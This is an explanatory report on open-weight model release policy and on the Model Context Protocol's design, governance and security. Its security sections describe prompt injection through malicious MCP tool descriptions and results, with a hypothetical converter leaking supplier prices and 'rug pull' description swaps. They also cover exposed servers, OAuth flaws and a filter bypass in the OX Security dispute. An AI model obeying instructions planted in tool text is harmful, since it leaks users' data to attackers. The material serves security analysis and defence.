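Some attackers were customers of AI companies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that it had banned their accounts. Attackers have a reason to become customers whenever the best model is available only as a service. If the company bans them, they have to use something weaker, so how much a ban limits them depends mainly on how far closed models are ahead of open ones. Krikorian would be right if that gap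 disappeared.

Krikorian also points out that most developers of frontier-class open weights, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are largely outside Washington's reach. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* concludes that enforcing a ban is futile and that people should prepare for powerful models without safeguards. This is a good argument against relying on American law alone, but it doesn't show that releasing the weights is safe. As a justification for release, it works best for a model no better than existing open ones. The developer of the most capable open model can't use this argument, because no comparable open model exists yet.

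Krikorian adds that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. But most are far less capable than frontier models. Only a few companies can afford to train a model like Kimi K3, so each company's decision about releasing weights matters. Moonshot and Z.AI have both taken steps to limit the risk from their own models, which suggests that developers outside the US government's reach still respond to these concerns.

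The counter-argument in AI Frontiers concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. It argues that governments should still permit them unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce, because without them everyone would have to rent capable AI from a few companies. When the article appeared in August 2025, it could still describe the advantage that the best models gave attackers as negligible. The 2026 tests make that hard to maintain for hacking, though much less is known about biology.

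Even so, the author would accept independent testing before release, as Amodei would. They disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. Releasing a model and waiting for clearer evidence of harm is reasonable if the developer can withdraw it later, but a developer cannot withdraw open weights.

### Protections that stay with the weights

A safeguard for an open model has to withstand attempts to remove it. The most direct approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining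 as models with safeguards added after the main training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool that found it. They were also small, and a well-funded attacker could retrain them for longer. Filtering therefore hinders misuse most when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

Hacking is harder to filter out because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026, by removing material about hacking from the training data and practice exercises while keeping general programming. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor,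 so other improvements outweighed the effect of the filtering.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that may already have the dangerous knowledge. While training the model, the developer simulates attempts to remove its safeguards and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. But a real attacker can try something the developer didn't simulate. *Deep Ignorance* reports that existing methods of adding safeguards after the main training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, whereas the filtered models withstood up to 10,000. Petropoulos and colleagues mention another criticism, that such protections can weaken a model's useful abilities, but think it is far too early to give up on tamper-resistant training.

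Amodei sees promise in modular training, on which Anthropic has worked with the company AE Studio. The developer would confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model and remove that part before publishing the weights. Verified specialists could still use the complete model through a service, whereas filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone. Amodei gives no results. A useful test would measure how much of the knowledge remains in the published part and how much training an attacker needs to restore the rest. The method would again be harder to apply to hacking.

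### Staged release

Since none of these protections is reliable yet, some researchers propose releasing models in stages. A developer first gives access to testers and selected defenders, then to more people, and publishes the weights only if the evidence from each stage is reassuring. Defenders get a head start, and the developer can still decide against publishing the weights at any point before the last stage. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

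There is some evidence that early access to a model helps companies find flaws. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study of 13 large American companies that had early access to Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, which couldn't get access. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic had chosen the 13 companies, so even the smaller figure may partly reflect how good they already were at finding flaws.

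A staged release is useful only if the stages are long enough. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released their findings on 23 July, including that the model's safeguards hadn't prevented attacks. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that Moonshot published the weights. Eleven days was enough time for a preliminary test but hardly enough to act on the results.

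Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that in mid-August the company gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 September. The weights were public by then, so the partners had at most about five weeks with the model before everyone else could get it. Large companies take longer than that on average just to install a critical patch.

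For the most capable models, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the last stage might never happen, and that only verified users with an approved purpose would get the weights. A hospital could then analyse its logs privately without the weights being public. But every recipient would hold a complete copy, and a single leak would have the same effect as publishing the weights.

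## How shared protocols connect agents and reduce fragmentation

A protocol is only useful if other people have it, so the arguments for keeping model weights private don't apply to MCP. The main reason to publish it is to save work. Suppose ten AI applications each need the same fifty tools, such as calendars, databases and design programs. If every pairing needs its own connector, developers have to write 10 × 50 = 500 of them. With one common protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, which takes 10 + 50 = 60 implementations.

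@IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* generalizes this comparison to n × m connectors against n + m implementations, and calls the second figure an ideal. If there are k rival protocols and everyone has to support them all, the count rises from 60 to 60 × k. Eight protocols take 480 implementations and nine take 540, which is more work than writing every connector separately.

The comparison also assumes that every application uses every tool. If each application needs only five of the fifty, separate connectors take slightly less work to build. The two approaches require equal work at six tools per application.

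| | Separate connectors | One protocol | Three rival protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten applications, each using all fifty tools | 500 | 60 | 180 |
| Ten applications, each using five of the tools | 50 | 60 | 180 |
| Adding an application that uses all the tools | 50 more | 1 more | 3 more |
| Adding a tool that all ten applications use | 10 more | 1 more | 3 more |

Many applications may use too few tools for a shared protocol to save work. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which 80.9% of client programs connected to a single MCP server. But one server can offer many tools, and a developer rarely knows in advance which ones users will want. The protocol helps new applications most, because each can reach every tool that already supports the protocol after one implementation.

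### One tool call, step by step

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of an agent that helps manage a restaurant and has to order ingredients urgently. The agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's stock system when, for instance, the manager asks whether there is enough flour for the weekend.

1. The manager types the question into an AI application, which MCP calls the host. The host contains a client for each server it connects to. One of these clients connects to the stock system's MCP server, a program that sits in front of the stock database.
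2. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. One of them is `check_stock`, which takes the name of an item.
3. The host gives the model this list together with the manager's question.
4. The model picks `check_stock` and fills in "flour". It can't run the tool itself, so its output is only a request.
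5. The host can ask the manager to approve the request, check it against a list of permitted tools, or go straight ahead.
6. The client sends the call. The server looks up the flour and returns the answer, say 12 kilograms.
7. The host passes the result to the model, which either answers the manager or asks for another tool.

In ordinary software, a programmer decides which function the program calls and when. Here the model decides while the program is running. This makes step 5 important, and MCP leaves it to whoever builds the host.

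Majeed and colleagues examined how developers handle user control over tools in 1,723 open source applications from GitHub, using AI models to classify the code and checking samples by hand. Only 37.2% of the applications hold a tool call until the user approves it, while 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance. A fifth do neither. Two applications can therefore follow MCP equally well and treat the same risky request very differently. Tools are also becoming more consequential. Another study that Majeed and colleagues cite found that tools that change something, rather than only read it, grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

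### What changed in July 2026

Until the revision of 28 July 2026, the client and server had to start by exchanging version numbers and lists of the features they supported. A server reached over the web could then issue a session number, which the client had to include in every later request.

That is harmless when there is only one copy of the server. A busy service runs many copies behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them, and only the copy that issued a session number held the data it referred to. Operators had to keep sending each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared memory. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, notes that this made large deployments complex even when the tool needed no data from earlier requests, as with looking up flour.

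The new version has no introduction and no session. The request for flour now looks like this, slightly shortened:

```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: check_stock

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_stock",
    "arguments": { "item": "flour" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "kitchen-helper", "version": "3.2"
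      }
    }
  }
}
```

Under the old rules, the client would have sent a separate message first, then added a line such as `Mcp-Session-Id: 58c1` to this request. Now the request carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it.

The top lines repeat the operation and the tool's name so that a gateway, a program that checks traffic on its way to the server, can apply a company's rules without reading the rest of the request. The restaurant could block `place_order` at the gateway and let `check_stock` through. According to the Model Context Protocol project's notes on the release, servers must reject a request if the top lines and the body don't match.

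Some tasks need memory, such as an order for ingredients that may take several calls, one for each item. The server can create the order and return its number, which the model then includes in every later call. The maintainers prefer this to hidden sessions because the model can see the number and pass it from one tool to another. @IT points out that the application now has to manage the memory, and that carrying many intermediate results through a long conversation is expensive.

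The revision also changed how a server requests input from the user during a call, such as confirmation that it should delete three files. The server used to hold a connection open while it waited. Now it returns the question to the client, which shows it to the user and resends the original call with the answer. A server may ask only while it is handling a request, so users don't get unprompted questions. The change was mainly meant to make servers easier to run, but it also brought a small safety gain. The database company Supabase, whose servers already worked without sessions, says its tools can now ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

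The drawback was that existing programs had to change. PPC Land (2026), an advertising industry publication, reported that advertising technology companies had to rebuild their agent servers. A common protocol makes some repairs easier and others harder. When a tool's interface changes, its maker updates one server, whereas before, ten connectors would have needed work. But a change to the protocol affects all 60 implementations at once.

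### What MCP leaves to other standards

The restaurant now needs flour, so its agent has to find a supplier. The suppliers have agents too, which can quote a price and a delivery time. The restaurant's agent could treat each of them as a tool, but a supplier's agent may need hours to answer, and it works for another company, which won't want to reveal the agent's tools and data.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is an open protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends it a task, and the two exchange messages until the task is done. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards so that agents can check who issued them. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts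 more than 150 supporting organisations, though an organisation can support a protocol without using it much. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives better evidence of use, reporting that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps.

The agent in Jones and Blount's example uses two more protocols to buy the flour, UCP for the checkout and AP2 for the payment. The order now involves four protocols, but they don't cancel the saving as rival protocols do, because k in the formula is the number of protocols that compete for the same job.

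AGENTS.md is simpler than a messaging protocol. It is a text file that a software project keeps with its code, containing instructions for any coding agent that works on it, such as which tests to run before submitting a change. Developers can write one such file instead of one for each coding product. OpenAI published the format in August 2025, and by December more than 60,000 open source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The file cannot enforce its instructions, so a model may read it and still skip the tests.

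Some rival protocols have consolidated. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which did much the same job as A2A, merged into it in August 2025. A year later, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all support MCP, though OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could each have promoted their own way of connecting tools.

Protocols for shopping are less settled. OpenAI has its own Agentic Commerce Protocol, which partly overlaps with UCP and AP2. There has also been no common format for companies that want to share an agent's instructions together with the MCP servers those instructions rely on. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) proposes a specification for this, governed outside the foundation.

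MCP's most persistent competitor may be the ordinary web interfaces that most online services already offer programmers. In March 2026 the chief technology officer of the AI search company Perplexity said it was dropping MCP internally for these interfaces, according to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*. The decision is unsurprising, because a company that controls both ends of a connection and has only a few applications gains little from a protocol designed to connect software from developers who haven't coordinated with each other. The same article reports that Cloudflare published a harsh analysis that month of how MCP's traditional design performs with agents at large scale. Cloudflare still stayed in the foundation and supported the July version on its release day.

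### Who sets the rules

The Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted MCP since December 2025, is a fund with its own governing board. Its eight platinum members at launch were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Membership had reached 146 organisations by February, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) appointed an AWS director to chair the board. By October the foundation hosted ten projects, including some contributed by Alibaba and Hugging Face.

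Companies join the foundation, but individuals run the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its governance rules tie each position to a person so that no single company can capture the protocol and people keep their roles when they change jobs. The maintainers still have employers. David Soria Parra, who invented MCP with a colleague and is one of its lead maintainers, works at Anthropic. The core maintainers, one level below, include McCaffrey of Microsoft and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

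Anyone can propose a change. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set out the route:

1. The author persuades a working group, a team responsible for one part of the protocol, to sponsor the proposal. If no group does so within 180 days, the proposal becomes dormant.
2. The author builds a working prototype. A design on paper isn't enough.
3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments.
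4. The author writes the text for the specification and completes a reference implementation, and somebody writes a conformance test.
5. The sponsor checks all this and marks the proposal final.

The conformance test is a recent requirement. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is in English, and programmers have to translate it into software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code for using MCP from a language such as Python or Ruby. According to the MCP proposal that introduced the requirement, later tests sometimes revealed that two "compliant" kits disagreed. Now every "must" and "should" in a proposal that changes visible behaviour needs either a test or a written reason for not having one. A kit has to pass all the tests to reach the top tier of official kits and 80% of them to reach the second. Passing them all isn't enough for the top tier, since the Ruby kit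 does so and is still in the second.

These tests make it more likely that programs built with different kits can communicate. But the rule doesn't apply to proposals that became final before it, and application developers don't have to run the tests. Of the applications that Majeed and colleagues could classify, 18.9% don't use an official kit for their side of the connection, so testing the official kits won't catch mistakes in that code. The tests also cover only the messages, so a server can pass all of them and still describe its tools so badly that models keep choosing the wrong one.

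In the July revision, the maintainers promised developers that they would wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature (telling people to stop adopting it) before removing it. They deprecated three features in the same revision, which will keep working until at least July 2027. They did not give twelve months' notice before removing sessions. They published the near-final text on 21 May and the final version ten weeks later, and said the change needed a clean break.

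### How much work does MCP save?

People usually measure MCP's success by downloads of its kits. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million a month, while the project's own announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put the figure close to 500 million. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads were over 700 million by late November, up from about 90 million a year earlier.

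The growth is real, but downloads don't measure interoperability, which is whether an application and a tool from different makers work together without extra code. Many companies' systems download a program's components again each time they build or test it, so one project can account for thousands of downloads. Someone who downloads a kit may also use it only to connect their own application to their own server, and the download counts the same whether or not the connection works.

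Tool calls are a better sign of use. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation doesn't give the January number, which may have been small. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find and use during that period.

The number of servers is also less impressive than it looks. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers in early December and could measure installations for 24,806 of them. Ten servers accounted for about 65% of those installations. Most of the listed servers may be of little use to anyone, although installation counts leave out servers that people reach over the web.

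Interoperability needs a different test, such as trying each of twenty applications with each of fifty servers from different makers and counting how many of the 1,000 pairings work without changes. To measure how hard it is to switch applications, testers could move a user from one to another and record how long it takes to get everything working again.

Majeed and colleagues' results suggest that switching applications would be harder than the protocol's supporters imply. MCP standardises the messages but not the way an application records which servers it uses. 85.2% of the applications keep this list in a file, but the file names vary. The most common, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the applications that use a file, and 23.5% of all the applications keep some or all of the list in a database. Someone who changes applications may therefore have to set up their servers again, which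 helps explain why developers who already use MCP still complain about reconfiguring it. The variation also makes it harder to write a program that checks which servers a company's applications depend on. The study covers only open source applications. Its data end in June 2026, but the July revision dealt with messages and didn't fix this.

The direct evidence about working time is also weak. Pinterest estimates that its employees' agents use MCP tools about 66,000 times a month and save 7,000 hours, or roughly six minutes per use. This doesn't show how much time the common protocol saved, because custom connectors to the same tools might have saved just as much. A Microsoft vice president says that MCP let the company's Foundry platform go from dozens of integrations to thousands. That is more relevant, but it comes without a figure for the work involved. A convincing study would compare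 similar teams connecting the same tools with and without MCP, and would include the work of keeping the connections running through a revision like July's.

According to the July announcement, developers told the project that they spend most of their integration time on authorisation, which means proving who may use a tool. MCP may have made everything else quick, or the message format may never have been the slow part. If the second explanation is right, replacing 500 connectors with 60 implementations saves much less than 88% of the work.

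Software makers now build MCP servers into their own products, which is the clearest sign that a shared protocol reduces duplicated work. In September 2026 the makers of two professional design programs, the video editor DaVinci Resolve Studio and the 3D package Cinema 4D, each added one. Each server works with every application that supports MCP, so its maker had to build it only once. The makers are also better placed than outsiders to keep the servers working when their products change.

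### The risk of standardising too early

InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* reports that when Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation, a commenter on the forum Hacker News called it "far too early" for a protocol barely a year old and still changing so much. People who object this way worry that early designs are often poor, and that once thousands of programs depend on one, it becomes so hard to change that people live with its flaws.

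MCP's original design didn't suit its later use. The Agentic AI Foundation explains in its guide to the July revision that MCP's inventors had in mind a single application, such as Claude's desktop program, connecting to a server on the same computer. Sessions are easy to track in that setup. The Model Context Protocol project's index dates the proposal to remove session tracking from the protocol to 18 June 2025, and the change took effect 13 months later. Monthly downloads grew about fivefold in the last eight of those months, so probably far more developers had to adapt than if the change had come in 2025.

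Other features changed direction even faster. "Sampling" let a server request a response from the host's model. A proposal from September 2025 extended the feature, and one from April 2026 deprecated it. The maintainers added "Tasks", a feature for long-running jobs, as an experiment in November 2025. In July they moved it out of the core protocol and changed it enough that early users had to rewrite their code.

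MCP began with mistakes, but its maintainers could still correct them when it was about 20 months old. Later mistakes may be harder to correct because more programs now depend on the protocol. The twelve-month promise that protects developers from sudden changes also slows corrections, since it keeps a bad feature in use for at least a year after the maintainers decide to drop it.

Waiting for a better design also has a drawback, because developers copy whatever is popular in the meantime. InfoQ quotes Simon Willison, who gives the example of the format that programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. Many other companies imitated it without a written specification, which produced dozens of slightly incompatible versions, and nobody had a procedure for fixing the design. In October 2026 OpenAI contributed Open Responses, a shared specification based on its newer format, to the Agentic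 AI Foundation (2026). Adopting a standard early, with a way to change it, seems better than letting incompatible copies spread.

To limit future mistakes, MCP's maintainers put new features in extensions, which developers can adopt or ignore and which can change without a new version of the whole protocol. Tasks is now an extension. A poor extension does less damage because fewer programs depend on it. But as more of MCP's useful features become optional, two programs that both support MCP will more often share only the basics.

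## Security flaws in a protocol that everyone shares

When an ordinary program queries a stock system for the amount of flour left, it can reject any answer that isn't a number. A model receives the answer as text, alongside the user's question, and that text can contain instructions. MCP servers send text to the model when they describe their tools and when they return results, and a malicious server can use either for prompt injection.

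Suppose the restaurant manager adds a free currency converter to the application that already connects to the stock system. The converter's description could include an instruction to look up the supplier price list first and add it to the request. The model might then fetch the prices from the stock system and send them to the converter, which couldn't have reached them itself. The damage a server can do therefore depends on what else the model can reach.

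A legitimate server can also pass on an attack, if its results include an email or web page in which somebody else has planted instructions. And a server can replace harmless tool descriptions with malicious ones after the user has approved it, which researchers call a "rug pull". Developers train models to resist planted instructions, but even Gemini 4 Argon sometimes followed them in Gray Swan's tests. The host can limit the damage by asking the user before each call, though most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied don't. The industry group Coalition for Secure AI (2026) writes that MCP and other agent systems have already leaked data.

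### What scans of public servers found

In *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Padilla (2026) looked for MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Over four scans in July 2026, Padilla collected addresses from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and server directories. Padilla sent each address MCP's opening message and confirmed 640 working servers from the replies. A program then tested 414 of them, and Padilla checked its more convincing findings by hand.

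The result was 68 reportable vulnerabilities. One server put users' search terms straight into a database command, so a specially written search could change what the command did. Another would fetch any web address a user gave it, including an internal one where the cloud provider keeps the server's credentials. Web developers have made both mistakes for decades, and both can cause harm without any error by a model.

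The program also flagged possible command injection on 38 servers and suspicious tool descriptions on 47. Those counts are less reliable than the 68, because Padilla hasn't yet measured how often the program is wrong. However, only one person verified the 68.

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. But a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. Padilla also tested only servers reachable without logging in and left out those that refused every request, so few servers with OAuth could have entered the sample. In the one scan that measured open access, 106 of 464 servers let anyone use their tools without a credential.

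*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered many more servers, found through two search engines for internet-connected machines.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 7,973 live | 414 tested |
| No OAuth | 70% | 92% |
| No credential of any kind | 41% | 23% (of 464 in one scan) |

Many of these servers may not have needed a login. A currency converter or a search tool for public documents can be open to anyone, like a public website. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a customer database that a company had meant for internal use and left open by mistake. Anyone could read its more than 5,000 records, which included names, phone numbers and addresses.

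What an open server can do therefore matters more than whether it has a login. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered to run commands on the server's own machine without asking for a credential. That is more worrying than the 91.8%, though one server can offer several of these tools. Padilla identified them largely from their names, descriptions and inputs, so some may run in a closed-off environment built for the purpose.

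Many public servers are probably short-lived experiments, since 193 of the 464 had disappeared three days later. But only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical (22%) had disappeared, compared with 43% of the rest.

Even servers that required a login often had a flawed one. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common ones, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new application register itself with a server automatically. MCP developers like this feature because it lets any application connect to any server, but an attacker can register in the same way.

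The 119 servers were probably less secure than average, because Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with automatic registration and had to leave out 316 that strict company access controls prevented them from testing. The result still shows that a server can use OAuth and be insecure.

### Servers, applications, kits and the protocol

A flaw in an official software kit can endanger everyone who builds with it, not just the users of one server. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) sorts published vulnerabilities by where they occurred. A search of the public CVE catalogue for January 2025 to February 2026 returned 119 records, but most were unrelated because "MCP" also stands for things like chip packaging and parts of the Linux kernel. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, left 24.

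| Where the flaw was | Number | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MCP server | 11 | Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git could be tricked into running commands | The server's maker, then whoever runs it |
| An AI application | 8 | A link could add a server to the application Dive without proper confirmation | The application's maker, then its users |
| A software kit | 5 | The TypeScript kit let a malicious web page reach a server on the user's own computer | The kit's maintainers, then every developer who uses it, then their users |

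In 18 of the 24 cases, the software did not check its inputs properly. According to He and colleagues, three cases came from gaps in the protocol itself, because the early specification described how programs should exchange messages but left out some of the protections they needed. The web-page attack in the table is one of these three, so it exploited flaws in both the protocol and the kit.

Twenty-one of the 24 flaws were rated high or critical, but the sample is small, and the ratings may reflect which flaws people bother to publish more than they reflect MCP itself. The split between rows is more useful because it shows that 19 of the flaws were in individual servers and applications, where repairing a kit would not have removed them. But counting each flaw once understates the danger from kits, because a single kit flaw can reach thousands of products.

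### The OX Security dispute

When an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the AI application usually starts it by running a command from its settings. The official kits run whatever command the application gives them. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the application gets an error, but only after the command has run.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes it as a design decision in the official kits for every supported programming language, and says that developers who use the kits inherit the flaw without knowing it. OX's researchers ran commands on six live platforms, and nine of the eleven server directories they tried accepted a malicious test entry. The company estimated that the affected software, including other developers' products built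 on the kits, had been downloaded more than 150 million times, and that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable.

OX had contacted Anthropic on 7 January. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how local servers work and said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX says Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and left it to developers to check what they pass to the kit. LangChain, which makes a widely used agent framework, gave a similar answer.

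The protocol's own rules for reporting flaws support Anthropic's position. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* argues that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has chosen to run the server. It adds that the kit's connection to local servers "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't confine the programs it starts.

This is a good answer when the danger is that the user installs a malicious server. Checking the start-up command would achieve little, because an attacker who wrote the server can put the harmful code in the server itself. A reader made this point in a comment under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

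The answer is weaker for a web service that lets visitors fill in the command. Visitors have no right to run programs on the company's machines, and the service's developers made a mistake by letting them. The kit only runs the command it is given, as any function for starting programs would. But OX lists ten products with flaws of this general kind and marks only three as patched. When so many teams make similar mistakes, the design is probably too easy to misuse.

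OX Security suggested two changes. Developers could let users choose only from a preset list of commands, which would protect the web service. Or the kit could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer switched on a setting with an alarming name. The setting wouldn't stop an attack by itself, but it would warn developers just as they were about to make the mistake, and it would take little effort to add.

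A looser list of permitted programs might not work. The makers of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, knew about the danger and allowed only certain programs. OX got past the restriction in one step by using a permitted program's option to run something else. OX presents this as proof that each product's own filter isn't enough, but a filter in the official kit would fail too unless it also controlled the options.

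OX's estimate of 200,000 seems to count systems that might contain the design, not systems an attacker could take over. An application that only runs commands written by its own developers isn't exposed, even if it uses the same kit. OX could see only 7,374 servers on the public internet, according to flyingpenguin. OX also sells a product that detects the problem. The six platforms where OX ran commands are better evidence than either total.

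For the July 2026 revision of MCP, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to how applications start local servers.

### When everyone has the same flaw

Suppose there are 100 agent frameworks, and each has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. The expected number of flawed frameworks is 100 × 0.05 = 5, whether the developers work separately or all use one design, because an average doesn't depend on whether the flaws occur together.

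The spread around that average differs greatly between separate and shared designs. With separate designs, at least one framework has a flaw 99.4% of the time, but more than ten have one only about 1% of the time. With one shared design, all 100 frameworks have a flaw 5% of the time, and none do the other 95%.

Real frameworks are in between, since they share a protocol and often a kit but also contain their own code. The middle row below is based on an assumed 1% chance of a flaw in the shared part and about a 4% chance of one in each framework's own code.

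| | No framework has a flaw | Expected number with a flaw | All 100 have a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate designs | 0.6% | 5 | Almost never |
| Partly shared | 1.6% | 5 | 1% |
| One shared design | 95% | 5 | 5% |

Harm probably rises faster than the number of flawed frameworks. If it rose in proportion, all three rows would be equally bad on average. A company can switch to another framework while it waits for a repair, but not if every framework has the same flaw. Security teams that can handle ten emergencies at once would almost always cope with flaws in separate designs, but 100 at once would overwhelm them. Attackers also have more reason to search for a flaw that works everywhere.

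The shared design greatly reduces the work of writing repairs. Developers have to write five different repairs on average with separate designs, but only a single repair 5% of the time with one shared design, which is a hundredth as much work. Sharing a design doesn't reduce the work of installing repairs, because the expected number of frameworks that have to adopt one is still five. Slow installation is already a problem in open source software.

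A shared design could also be safer. If the 100 teams pooled their reviewers and cut the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1%, the expected number of flawed frameworks would fall from five to one, but there would still be a 1% chance that all 100 had the same flaw. These percentages are invented for illustration. Supporters of common standards need to show that a shared design is safer by enough to make up for occasionally failing everywhere at once.

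Many vulnerabilities come from patterns that several kits share, according to Model Context Protocol's policy, so having separate kits for different programming languages provides limited protection. When the maintainers of one kit receive a report, they check whether other kits are affected and try to coordinate the repairs, so that publishing a fix for one kit doesn't leave users of another exposed.

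### One repair for everyone

The login rules in the July 2026 revision are a chance to see how well a shared repair works in practice. Logging in to an MCP server with OAuth involves a separate login service, which OAuth calls an authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process, which in outline is:

1. The AI application contacts the MCP server, which refuses the request and tells the application where to find its login service.
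2. The application records the login service's identity and opens its page in the user's browser.
3. The user logs in and approves the access. The login service sends the application a one-time code.
4. The application exchanges the code for a token, a string of characters that it includes in every later request to the MCP server.

An application connected to twenty servers may deal with twenty login services. In a mix-up attack, a dishonest login service tricks the application into sending it a code that came from an honest one. The Model Context Protocol project says these attacks are more common in MCP because one application typically connects to many servers. Under the new rules, login services should send their identity along with the code. The application must compare that identity with the one it recorded in step 2 and stop if they differ.

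| July 2026 change | Problem | What remains optional |
|---|---|---|
| Applications check the login service's identity | Mix-up attacks | Login services should send their identity but don't have to |
| Applications keep separate credentials for each login service | An application reuses one service's credentials with another | Nothing, for applications that store credentials |
| Applications identify themselves with a published profile | Flaws in automatic registration | Automatic registration is still allowed |
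| Applications say whether they are desktop or web programs when they register | Login services reject desktop programs by mistake | Nothing, where an application registers automatically |
| Clearer instructions for finding login services, renewing access and adding permissions | Failed or repeated logins | Login services can still decline to renew access without a new login |

The identity check, separate credentials and published profiles make attacks harder, while the other changes mostly stop legitimate logins from failing. The identity check doesn't protect an updated application until the honest login service has updated too, because the application skips the check if a service doesn't send its identity and has never announced that it would. The maintainers expect a later revision to require login services to send their identity.

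Published profiles are meant to replace automatic registration, which Zhou and colleagues found was often flawed. With a published profile, an application identifies itself by a web address where the login service can read its details. But under MCP's twelve-month rule, servers can keep using automatic registration until at least July 2027.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that the changes apply established login practices to MCP without adding fundamentally new concepts. That should make them easier for companies to adopt, since many already run OAuth systems. But for 16 months after MCP adopted OAuth, its rules didn't require a check for which a standard already existed.

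The largest gap is that MCP still doesn't require a login. A public server that lets anyone run commands can fully comply with the July revision. Servers on the user's computer are exempt from the login rules and get their credentials from the computer instead, so the changes don't affect the weakness that OX described. A login also only identifies the user to the server. It doesn't prevent the server from planting instructions in its tool descriptions.

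Optional logins make sense for the currency converter. Padilla argues that the problem is the default, because the quickest way to set up an MCP server on the web leaves it without a login. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis once had the same default, and their users had to fix exposed systems afterwards. Padilla wants the kits to turn logins on by default, so that developers would have to turn them off deliberately. Developers could still run public servers, and the company with the open customer database might have noticed its mistake.

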